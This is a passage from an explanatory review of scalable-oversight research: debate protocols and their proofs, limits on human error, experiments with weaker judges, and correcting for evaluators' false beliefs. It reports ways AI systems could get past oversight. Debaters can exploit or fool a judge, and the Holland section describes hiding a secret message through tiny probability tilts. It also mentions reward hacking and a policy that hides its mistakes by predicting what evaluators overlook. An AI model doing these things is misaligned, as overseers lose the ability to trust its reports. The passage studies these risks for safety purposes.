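Alice could still shade every probability by an amount too small for the judge to detect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that small shifts in the steps change the outcome only a little. Let M be the plan, O the probabilities of people's actual answers, and O′ any other set of probabilities. The plan is K-Lipschitz if

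|P(M accepts, given O) − P(M accepts, given O′)| < K × (largest difference between O and O′ on any question)

Suppose a plan approves a contract only if people approve each of its 100 clauses. If they are certain to approve every clause, the contract is certain to pass. If each clause has a 99% chance of approval, the contract has a 37% chance of passing. Lowering each clause's chance by one point lowers the contract's chance by 63 points, so K is at least 63. A plan that asks people about only one clause, picked at random, has a K of about 1.

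The value of K determines how many human answers the judge needs when Bob objects:

d = 150K, rounded up

r = 192 × d² × ln 100

Bob wins if the share of "yes" answers differs from Alice's figure by at least 1/(4d). The published rule has "log 100", but the proof works only with a natural logarithm. For K = 1, d is 150 and

r = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million

At one minute per answer, settling one disputed step would take one person about 166 years of full-time work. The judge needs so many answers because she has to detect a discrepancy of only about 0.17 percentage points. The proof also uses a cautious bound on sampling error. With a standard approximation instead, about two million answers would give the same reliability. The number of answers grows with the square of K, so the published rule requires two billion at K = 10.

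Even then, a single debate guarantees only that Alice can win at least 60% of the time if her claim is right, and that Bob can hold her to at most 40% if it is wrong. An overseer would need the majority result of about 130 debates to be 99% sure whether the claim is right.

The theorem therefore proves that such a protocol is possible, not that it is practical. Carrying out the plan once takes at most one human answer per step, so with these constants a disputed debate saves human effort only if the plan has more than about 20 million steps. The important result is that the number of human answers a debate needs doesn't grow with the length of the plan. The honest debater's work also stays manageable, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. But at K = 1 an honest Alice has to predict people's answers to within about a tenth of a percentage point, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues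 acknowledge that AI systems may not be able to do this.

The protocol also uses people's usual answers as its standard. If 80% of people wrongly see a flaw in a sound study, Alice loses if she says only 20% would see one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what to do when people are wrong about some questions.

### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight. To deal with such errors, Irving (2025) proposes a debate protocol in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that doesn't require knowing which questions the judge gets wrong. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions in some distribution μ, which specifies how often each question comes up. Alice argues for a claim and Bob against it. Bob may choose a set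 of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ and replace the human answer with his own whenever the debate reaches one of them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives any replacement Bob is allowed to make.

In the debate about primes, an honest Bob would put 91 in his set and overrule the judge. But a dishonest Bob can overrule correct answers, so true claims need a margin of safety. Suppose ε is 1% and μ weights every number below a million equally. People may then be wrong about 10,000 numbers, and Bob may overwrite another 10,000.

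- The claim that there are fewer than 70,000 primes is false. People's mistakes could bring the count down from 78,498 to 68,498, but Bob can correct them all and win.
- The claim that there are fewer than 100,000 primes is true and always survives. Human errors and Bob's changes together can raise the count only to 98,498.
- The claim that there are fewer than 90,000 primes is also true, but Alice may lose, because the same errors could push the count past 90,000.

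Bob can defeat any exact count by changing one answer. The protocol has to work wherever the errors fall, as in a liar game, where a cap limits the number of lies but not where they occur.

Bob usually can't write down his whole set, because there are too many possible questions. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. For each question that comes up, Cliff is asked whether to reject the human answer and is then reset, so he can't adapt his choices as the debate goes on. Asking Cliff about questions drawn from μ shows, without any human effort, whether he rejects too many answers. But Cliff has to work out which answers to reject without seeing how the debate unfolds. Irving would prefer to build up Cliff's choices during the debate but doesn't know how, because different branches of an argument can depend on the same question.

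### Which questions count, and how to set ε

The protocol's guarantee depends on the choice of μ. One option is the questions people normally face, but even if people get only 1% of those wrong, trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%. Another option is the questions trained debaters put to the judge. Developers can collect these by running the debates, but people may be wrong about far more of them. Irving stresses that the bound on people's errors remains an assumption in both cases.

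In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, objected that nobody can test ε by experiment, because many of the questions that matter have no correct answers available to compare with the human ones. Irving replied that a larger team with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers, and that comparing these with ordinary answers gives some idea of ε if μ is known. Otherwise, he suggested, developers could raise ε until debate stops being useful for the task and then lower it a little.

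The first reply helps with mistakes that come from haste or lack of expertise, but it can't reveal mistakes that the experts also make. The second is to find the largest ε that is feasible for developers, which may be smaller than the share of questions people get wrong. Irving admits that this option "isn't amazing". Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, points out that people make more errors when tired, rushed or manipulated. A debater who can manipulate the judge could therefore push her error rate above ε during the debate.

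Dai also objects that Bob's power to overrule the judge may defeat true claims even when the judge never errs. He imagines replacing the judge with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that always correctly determines whether a computer program will eventually stop. Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program stops. If μ covers all programs equally, the questions relevant to this one are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can overwrite all of their answers. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle.

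Irving's replies don't address this objection, which applies whenever only a few of the questions in μ bear on the claim. It doesn't apply to the debate about primes, because every number below a million affects the count. Limiting μ to questions relevant to the claim would stop Bob from overwriting them all, but the protocol would then have to assume that people rarely err on that topic.

Later work removes the second debater by making a similar assumption. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives proofs for procedures whose output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human answers change. If such a procedure gives the wrong output and everything else in it is correct, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong. If ε is 5%, checking 90 answers at random would then find a wrong one 99% of the time. The paper suggests making more procedures robust by rephrasing questions or taking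 a majority of several people's answers, but neither removes mistakes that people share. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) also covers only robust procedures.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead covers a person who checks one model's claims. Its guarantees depend on the user supplying limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. Dai's first objection applies here too, because someone has to establish those limits.

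### Flaws that neither debater can find

Even with a perfect judge, an honest debater may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after it arose unplanned in experiments.

Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes and Alice claims that x is prime. Bob can quickly find out that she is wrong by using the Miller–Rabin test, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob can't tell which one, because factoring such a number is so hard that widely used encryption relies on the difficulty. If he has to choose a range for Alice to divide further, he can only guess, and he will usually choose one where she is right.

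The protocol for random human answers avoids the problem by making Alice write out every step in a form that people could check. This is a heavy requirement. For a large software change, she would have to document how and why every part works. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) lets Alice leave most of the argument unwritten but changes what Bob has to do. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each one is true.

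Alice then chooses a subclaim to examine further and states whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. She divides it in turn, and Bob gives estimates for the new parts. If these imply that his earlier estimate was wrong in the direction she named, she gains in proportion to the size of the error, but she loses if they imply the opposite. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

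In the example with ten ranges, Bob believes that exactly one range contains a factor but doesn't know which, so he gives each range a 90% chance of containing none. He can do this while being certain that Alice's overall claim is false. To make a large gain, Alice would have to pick the range with the factor, and she doesn't know which it is either. She usually picks a range without a factor, where Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If that range is divided into ten again, his estimate for each smaller range is off by about one point.

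Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any strategy Alice might use, some Bob can limit her average gain from false claims without much more computing power than she has. But the formula for this Bob's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. The factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also uses the correct answers to construct Bob. Developers don't have those answers, so they would have to hope that training finds him.

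### Stable and unstable arguments

An honest Alice can still lose if her argument is fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a step in an argument ρ-stable if small errors in the subclaims can change the conclusion only in proportion. Suppose that each subclaim's answer has at most a probability δ of being wrong, in whatever combination does the most damage. The conclusion must then be wrong with a probability of at most

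ρ × δ

Their example is a claim that most of the research on a drug supports it. Here are three ways to argue from 99 studies.

| Argument | Wrong subclaims needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 studies support the drug, and a majority is enough | 17 of the 66 | About 4 |
| 50 studies support the drug, and a majority is enough | 1 of the 50 | 50 |
| All 99 studies must support the drug, and all do | 1 of the 99 | 99 |

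Suppose the claim is true and Bob wants to deny it. With 50 supporting studies, he can allege that exactly one is wrong, say he doesn't know which, and give each a 98% chance of being right. That is enough to reject the claim, but each estimate is only two percentage points off, so Alice gains very little by challenging any of them. With 66 supporting studies, he would have to allege that at least 17 were wrong and lower the average estimate to about 74%, which gives Alice a large error to challenge.

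This dishonest Bob behaves just like the honest Bob who couldn't find the factor, so the protocol rejects true arguments of this kind along with false ones. Without stability, Alice may be unable to win with a true claim, which makes the protocol less useful. Safety doesn't depend on stability, because Bob can defend himself against false claims even when the argument is unstable. An overseer who is wrong about which arguments are stable will therefore lose some correct answers but won't accept more incorrect ones.

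The restriction rules out long chains of reasoning in which every link must hold, including most mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to a proof checker such as Lean and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Sometimes a conclusion that could be proved by a long chain also has a stable argument. For example, a prime passes every round of the Miller–Rabin test, while an odd composite number fails at least three quarters of the possible rounds. If Alice doesn't choose the rounds, passing most of 99 rounds is strong evidence that x is prime, and one mistaken result can't overturn it.

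These theorems are new, and researchers are still finding mistakes in them. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later became coauthors found and corrected the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### Objecting that an argument is too fragile

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, meaning its ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a question the judge can answer.

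Bob doesn't need to know where the mistake is. If Alice falsely claims that 66 of 99 studies support the drug and that a majority is enough, at least 17 of the 66 must be lies. A random choice among the 66 therefore lands on a lie about a quarter of the time. For other arguments, a standard calculation tells Bob how often to pick each subclaim so that his chance of landing on a lie is at least 1/ρ. If the argument has d levels of subclaims, he catches a false claim with a probability of at least

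1/ρᵈ

With ρ = 4 and three levels, one debate in 64 would catch a false claim, so about 290 debates would catch it 99% of the time. Each debate takes one human judgment. If each claim were split into 99 subclaims at every level, checking every question at the bottom of the argument would take 970,299 judgments.

This protocol also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate, which works only on average over a set of questions and needs a Bob suited to the particular Alice he faces. In the new protocol, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also proved that the number of human judgments it uses, real or predicted, is close to the minimum. If every available argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ at each level, Bob and the judge together need a number of judgments that grows in proportion to ρᵈ. This limit applies to any protocol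 that learns about human judgment only by asking for verdicts, so doing better would require some knowledge of how people reach them.

Li and colleagues assume that the judge's final answers are right, but their method suggests how many systematic errors a debate could withstand. Suppose a trusted program makes the random choices, so that a dishonest Bob can't lead the debate to a question the judge gets wrong. In a debate with d levels of subclaims, Alice's lies must make up at least 1/ρᵈ of the questions the program would reach. If the judge is wrong about that many, she could miss every lie. An honest Alice also loses whenever the program reaches a question the judge gets wrong. In the worst case, dishonest claims therefore lose more often than honest ones only if the judge is wrong about less than half of 1/ρᵈ of the questions. With ρ = 4, that limit is 12.5% for one level of subclaims,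 but only 0.8% for three. Deeper debates let an overseer supervise larger arguments, but only if she makes fewer systematic errors.

### What a correct verdict leaves open

A debate can reach the right verdict and still influence the judge in ways she didn't ask for. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater, Alice, can prove that it is using only true evidence, but choose evidence that suggests neglected maintenance is the cause. The judge then reaches the right verdict but also forms a view about who is to blame, a question nobody has debated.

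Holland and colleagues analysed this freedom in the protocol for random human answers. Alice has a secret yes-or-no message. At each step, she raises her stated probability by a small amount Δ for one message and lowers it by the same amount for the other. If Δ is below 1/(16d), an honest Bob will almost never have grounds for a successful challenge, and her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the plan itself accepts the claim. But the hints add up. Over T steps, the information they convey grows at least in proportion to

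Δ² × T

until the record gives away the whole message.

The hints can be extremely small. At K = 1, Δ is at most about 0.04 percentage points, so Alice would need several million steps for Δ² × T to reach 1. For ordinary debates, the bridge example is more worrying than the formula, because a debater who can choose among true arguments doesn't need millions of steps to leave an impression. The formula also measures only how much information the record contains, not whether the judge notices it or is misled by it.

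As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge a persistent tilt across the last W steps, even if no single step is far enough off to dispute. This catches shifts of 1/(d√W) or more, and a debater who uses them wins at most one time in 150. An honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. The window has to cover more than 256 steps before the check catches any shifts that were previously safe. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes a window four times as long and gives the judge more work. Alice could also avoid the check, which averages the errors, by tilting some steps up and others down in a pattern readable to someone who knew the code. The check doesn't apply to her choice of evidence about the bridge, where every statement is accurate.

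## What experiments with weaker judges have found

The debate theorems describe ideal debaters and a judge who answers the final small question correctly. Most experiments have tested a simpler setup, in which two language models exchange a few short speeches and a person or a smaller model decides which is right. Debate improves the verdicts in some cases and has no effect in others, depending largely on why the judge needed help.

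### Missing evidence and missing ability

A judge may need help because she lacks evidence or because she can't work out what the evidence means. The early experiments mostly concerned missing evidence. Researchers used questions about long stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of argument didn't help people answer. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate led people to the right answer more often than consultancy did. Khan and colleagues got the same result in 2024 with language models as debaters. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but stronger consultants made them less accurate, because the judges agreed with a strong consultant more often whether or not it was right.

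Part of this benefit came from showing the judge passages she hadn't read, and the benefit shrank when she could see the whole story. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, had weak language models judge stronger ones on problems in mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge could see everything, as reviewers of AI-written code usually can. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller there, and debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for an answer without help.

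The usual form of consultancy is also a weak baseline for debate. The experimenter makes the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts the consultant is right only 50% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that many of the errors people made in such consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A deployed system normally argues for the answer it considers correct, and researchers call consultancy that works this way open consultancy. If the consultant is right 75% of the time, a judge who always trusts it is also right 75% of the time, which makes open consultancy much harder for debate to beat.

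### A critic that is better than the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate against open consultancy when the judge could see everything. Each debate had four steps:

1. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem.
2. A critic, running on the same model, decided whether it agreed with the solution.
3. The two argued for two rounds, each writing without seeing what the other was writing in that round.
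4. A weaker model read the problem, the solution and the speeches, and decided whether the solution was correct.

Consultancy used the same setup without the critic. The problems were 976 programming exercises and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from coloured grids and applies it to a new one. Tests determined whether a program was correct, and a hidden answer grid determined whether a puzzle solution was.

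Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. For each of the two classes,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything scores only 0.43, because its F1 for incorrect solutions is zero.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debaters solve alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate (points of macro-F1) |
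|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0, or 7.3 with simpler instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two differences are small enough to be chance. In the other three pairs, debate helped mainly by making judges accept fewer wrong solutions, which lowered their false-positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. They rejected about as many correct solutions as before, so J rose by roughly 0.07 to 0.10. If a system will train on the verdicts, accepting fewer wrong solutions is more valuable than rejecting fewer correct ones, because training reinforces the mistakes that judges accept. A proposer's explanation by itself made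 judges more likely to accept a solution, whether or not it was right. The critic gave them something specific to check, such as an input on which the program failed.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening speech. Judges who saw only the openings reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming exercises, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not help judges as much, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. An overseer who only needs a label can therefore ask for one solution and one independent critique, and skip the rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues did not test whether rebuttals are useful when the debaters themselves are being trained.

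They explain the difference between the pairs by two conditions:

- The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees only the problem and the solution.
- The judge must check what the critic claims instead of merely repeating it.

Neither condition held in the two pairs without a gain. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts for signs that the judge had checked the solution itself. They found such signs in 82% of the gpt-oss judge's consultancies but only 31% of its debates, and in 67% of the Qwen3-4B judge's consultancies and 53% of its debates. In the three pairs with a gain, they found them in at least 91% of debates.

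Debate did nothing for some models, even though every model in the experiment was better at recognising a correct solution than at producing one. The judge has this advantage as much as the critic does, so it doesn't give the critic any knowledge that the judge lacks.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. A measure unrelated to the gains would still rank the three successful pairs above the other two one time in ten, and Elasky and colleagues considered several measures, which makes a chance match more likely. The two conditions also failed in the same pairs, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The successful pairs used the most capable models, which could also explain the gains. Elasky and colleagues describe their explanation as a hypothesis. An overseer can test it with little effort before relying on debate, by comparing the critic with the judge on problems with known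 answers.

In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's, so an overseer could have obtained labels of similar quality from the critic's verdicts alone. She would need a judge only if she didn't trust the critic. But these critics were free to agree with a correct solution, and nobody had trained them to win by any means. The experiment therefore measures how well a weak judge uses sincere criticism. It provides little evidence about how well such a judge resists a critic that argues whatever will persuade it, which is the danger that debate is meant to address.

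Some judges may be too weak to follow an argument between two stronger models. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes an alternative in which the two models work through their disagreement step by step and the judge checks the consensus they reach. With one pair of models, this method beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge, but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse than debate for stronger judges. A consensus is easier to follow than a dispute, but the method offers no protection when both models make the same mistake.

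These experiments measure judges' verdicts but not what a system learns from them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent projects that did train on debates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found less reward hacking than in ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model scores answers without a debate. In the other project, training on a weaker judge's verdicts improved the debaters' mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Better verdicts can therefore improve training without removing the incentive to fool the judge.

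### Widening the gap between judge and debaters

An overseer would like to know how quickly a judge loses its value as the debaters pull ahead. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated this with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. They treated debate as a game that the judge wins by choosing the correct side. If E_J is the judge's rating in this game and E_D is the debaters', the judge wins with probability

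1 / (1 + 10^((E_D − E_J)/400))

A judge with the same rating as the debaters wins half the time, one rated 100 points lower wins 36% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

Engels and colleagues rated each model separately as a judge and as a debater, based on its results against the others. They compared these ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on the answers of competing models. They assumed that skill at the game stays at a minimum for models too weak to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once a model plays as well as the game allows.

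On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the judges' ratings rose with general ability, while the debaters' ratings hardly changed. A more capable debater also faced a more capable opponent, so it was no harder to judge. Engels and colleagues consider this promising because it suggests that a good judge could remain useful against very persuasive debaters. Two other sets of questions showed a similar pattern, but on a fourth neither judges nor debaters improved much.

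The paper then uses the fitted lines to estimate how well a trusted model could oversee one with a general rating 400 points higher. The trusted model could do this directly or through a chain of models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. Every link has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and three links that each work 80% of the time all work only 51% of the time. With the best number of links, the estimated success rate for debate was 51.7% at the 400-point gap and lower at larger gaps.

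The same calculation gave 10.0% for finding a backdoor in a program and between 9% and 14% for two other games. Debate's figure is far higher, but it also has a higher baseline, because a judge who tosses a coin is right in half of all debates, while a player who acts at random almost never wins the other games. A judge who is right 51.7% of the time on both kinds of answer has a J of about 0.03. Even if all its errors were random, it would need around 1,200 verdicts to convey one bit of information.

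The 51.7% is also an extrapolation. The general ratings of the study's models ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so no judge faced debaters 400 points above it. Recchia and colleagues also object that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the stronger judges may have known more of the answers without being better at evaluating arguments. In that case, their advantage would disappear on questions that only the debaters could answer.

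### Debates in front of people

Carro and colleagues tested debate in experiments with 507 participants. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, and wrote pairs of specific claims about them, one true and one false. For example, a participant who believed that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed would probably misjudge a claim about how the United States regulated them in the 1970s. About half the participants began with such a mistaken general belief. Some participants chose between two claims, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one claim each, and chose again. Others questioned a single consultant that defended either the true claim or the false one.

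| What people did | Correct before | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, with answers combined by majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate in the table are unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than it looks. The percentages correspond to 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. In groups this small, chance could easily explain both the nine-point difference between their final scores and the gap between 57.6% and the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve.

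People who were highly confident after reading a debate were right more often. Overall, 61.3% of readers were right, compared with 75.0% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. An overseer could keep only the confident verdicts, but she would discard almost three quarters of all verdicts. Group discussion did not improve accuracy. In the discussion groups, 63.0% of people were right after reading the debate and 62.2% after discussing it.

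Language models gained less consistently as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing. One likely reason these debates could do harm is that one debater always had to defend a false answer, whereas the critics in the code and puzzle experiments could agree when the solution was right.

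A small chess experiment illustrates the same difficulty. In *Deception Chess*, a weak player faces a computer and takes advice from three stronger players, two of whom secretly want him to lose. Its organiser, who writes as Zane, ran only two games. *Deception Chess* describes the one played in November 2023, which the advised player won. He had concentrated on judging the moves rather than working out whom to trust, and felt he was playing better than he could have alone. But afterwards he put a 70% probability on one of the liars being the honest adviser.

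That liar had given mostly good advice to build up trust, and the computer collapsed before he could use that trust. He even prevented a blunder when the honest adviser recommended a queen move. The liar invented a worry that the queen might get trapped, and the worry turned out to be correct. In the other game, a beginner who was short of time made a decisive mistake on a dishonest adviser's recommendation, although the honest adviser had warned him against it.

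One win and one loss are too few to show how often people would succeed. Zane also points out that the skill gap in the winning game was smaller than he had wanted. But the games do illustrate that choosing good moves and identifying an honest adviser are different tasks, since a player can choose good moves for a long time and still be unprepared when a trusted adviser betrays him.

### Trusting an answer that is usually right

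People who oversee a capable system usually know that it is right more often than they are, and knowing this can make their oversight look more effective than it is. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people alone. The people seemed to have learned to question the model and catch its mistakes.

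Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggest a simpler explanation for part of the result. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had written 4.5 messages on average, and those who answered incorrectly had written 5.6. People did best when they sent no messages. We would expect this if they answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

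Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the others, while the model gets 75% right whether or not she knows the answer. Alone, she scores 40%. If she answers what she knows and defers on everything else, the pair scores

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 80%

which beats both of them. But she has corrected the model only where she didn't need it. Once the model also knows everything she knows, the pair does no better than the model alone, and she catches none of its remaining mistakes. Those are the mistakes that matter when overseeing a system more capable than oneself.

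The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because hard questions may have caused both longer conversations and more wrong answers. The pattern also didn't appear in Bowman and colleagues' other test, which asked about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed. Few people could have known those answers in advance, so the gain on that test needs another explanation.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants could answer these questions. Each question had two possible answers, and the model was right 75% of the time when asked directly.

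In the smaller task, 192 people answered four questions each with the help of GPT-3.5. They were right 55% of the time before talking to it and 71% afterwards, but would have done better by accepting its answers without discussion. Half of them had first read arguments for both sides, a kind of one-turn debate. This half scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading the arguments made people less inclined to follow the model, and more accurate when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that last comparison, so it needs repeating.

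On 72 occasions, someone reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation and gave arguments for it. In another 40, the person noticed contradictions in the model's responses, pieced together the answer from those responses, or did both. Catching contradictions will probably work less well on stronger models, whose wrong answers tend to be more consistent.

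The larger experiment gave people more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. The participants saw an answer from GPT-4, were told that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half also received six questions from GPT-4 that might help them check its answer.

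| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People with GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| The same, with suggested research questions | 73% |
| Ten people with online research only | 73% |

Each participant had therefore done around 16 hours of research and scored no better than if they had copied GPT-4. The suggested questions didn't help, perhaps because many of them were poor. For the 12 questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the truth. Two of the ten people who never saw an AI answer scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw one. That group is too small to show that the AI's answers held people back, but it shows that good researchers could find many of the correct answers.

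Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. When participants found no evidence against the answer, they often took that as support for it. One participant who could not settle a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

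But it is reasonable to become somewhat more confident in an answer after looking for errors and finding none. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research would expose a wrong answer one time in five. A person who finds nothing wrong should raise her confidence to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8), or 79%. If the answer is in fact wrong, she will have become more confident in it even though she reasoned correctly. Participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so their research had some value. Their explanations suggest that many gave too much weight to finding nothing, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this bias from the small increase that the evidence justified.

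Either explanation is a problem for an overseer. Her research is a weak test of the system's answer, and when a wrong answer passes, she becomes more confident in a mistake she has little chance of finding. This may happen even if she never sees the answer. Someone investigating whether a capable model is safe can guess that the model's answer would be yes, and may start out inclined to believe it.

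These results concern simple forms of help, not full debates. Still, when Recchia and colleagues published them, they knew of no oversight method that had beaten open consultancy in tests with human judges and a leading model. Elasky and colleagues have since beaten it, but with language models as judges. Carro and colleagues used human judges, but their consultant had to defend a false claim half the time, so it is still unclear whether any method beats open consultancy when the judges are human.

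### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

When an evaluator is mistaken, developers can give her better evidence or interpret her feedback differently. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose working out what the evaluator thinks the system did and treating her feedback as a judgment of that behavior. For example, the people who approved of the hovering robot hand were right to prefer grasping but wrongly believed that the video showed it. Developers who knew about this false belief could reward grasping instead of hovering.

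The method rests on several premises. The evaluator cares about a limited set of features, and the value of a behaviour is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much she cares about it. Her feedback follows the same formula, except that it uses the features she believes are present:

value = Σ (true strength of feature × weight)

feedback = Σ (believed strength of feature × weight)

The developers know which features matter, how strongly each one is present in a behaviour, and what the evaluator believes about the examples she sees. The only unknowns are the features' weights, which the developers learn from her feedback.

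Suppose a reviewer cares about whether a program works and whether it has a security flaw. She gives 10 points to a working program without a flaw and 4 points to a working program in which she notices one. Her scores imply weights of 10 for working and −6 for a flaw. She also gives 10 points to a third working program because she overlooks its flaw. Developers who know about the flaw can use her own weights to correct the score to 4, without her having to become a better reviewer.

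The calculation fails if she never notices a flaw in any program. Any weight for flaws then fits her feedback equally well, including a positive one that would reward a system for writing insecure code. Lang and Forré prove that her values can be recovered if the true features of every possible behaviour can be written as a combination of the features she believed she saw. She can misunderstand some examples, as long as she recognises each important feature in at least one.

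A wrong model of the evaluator's beliefs can be worse than none. If the developers assume that she noticed the flaw in the third program, they will read her 10 points as evidence that flaws don't bother her. In practice, nobody can list all the features a person cares about or everything she believes about a long program. Lang and Forré therefore let the developers use a richer model of the evaluator instead of an exact one, as long as it can reproduce every combination of values and feedback that the true model could. Her feedback must still be informative enough to identify her values, which becomes harder as the model gains features.

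Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI system. Interpretability researchers have found that simple linear calculations can translate some of these representations into concepts people recognise, as the theory requires. The proposal is preliminary, and Lang and Forré did not test it on real evaluators. It would also require a system that can predict what a person will overlook. Developers could use those predictions to correct the person's feedback, but a policy that can make the same predictions could use them to hide its mistakes.
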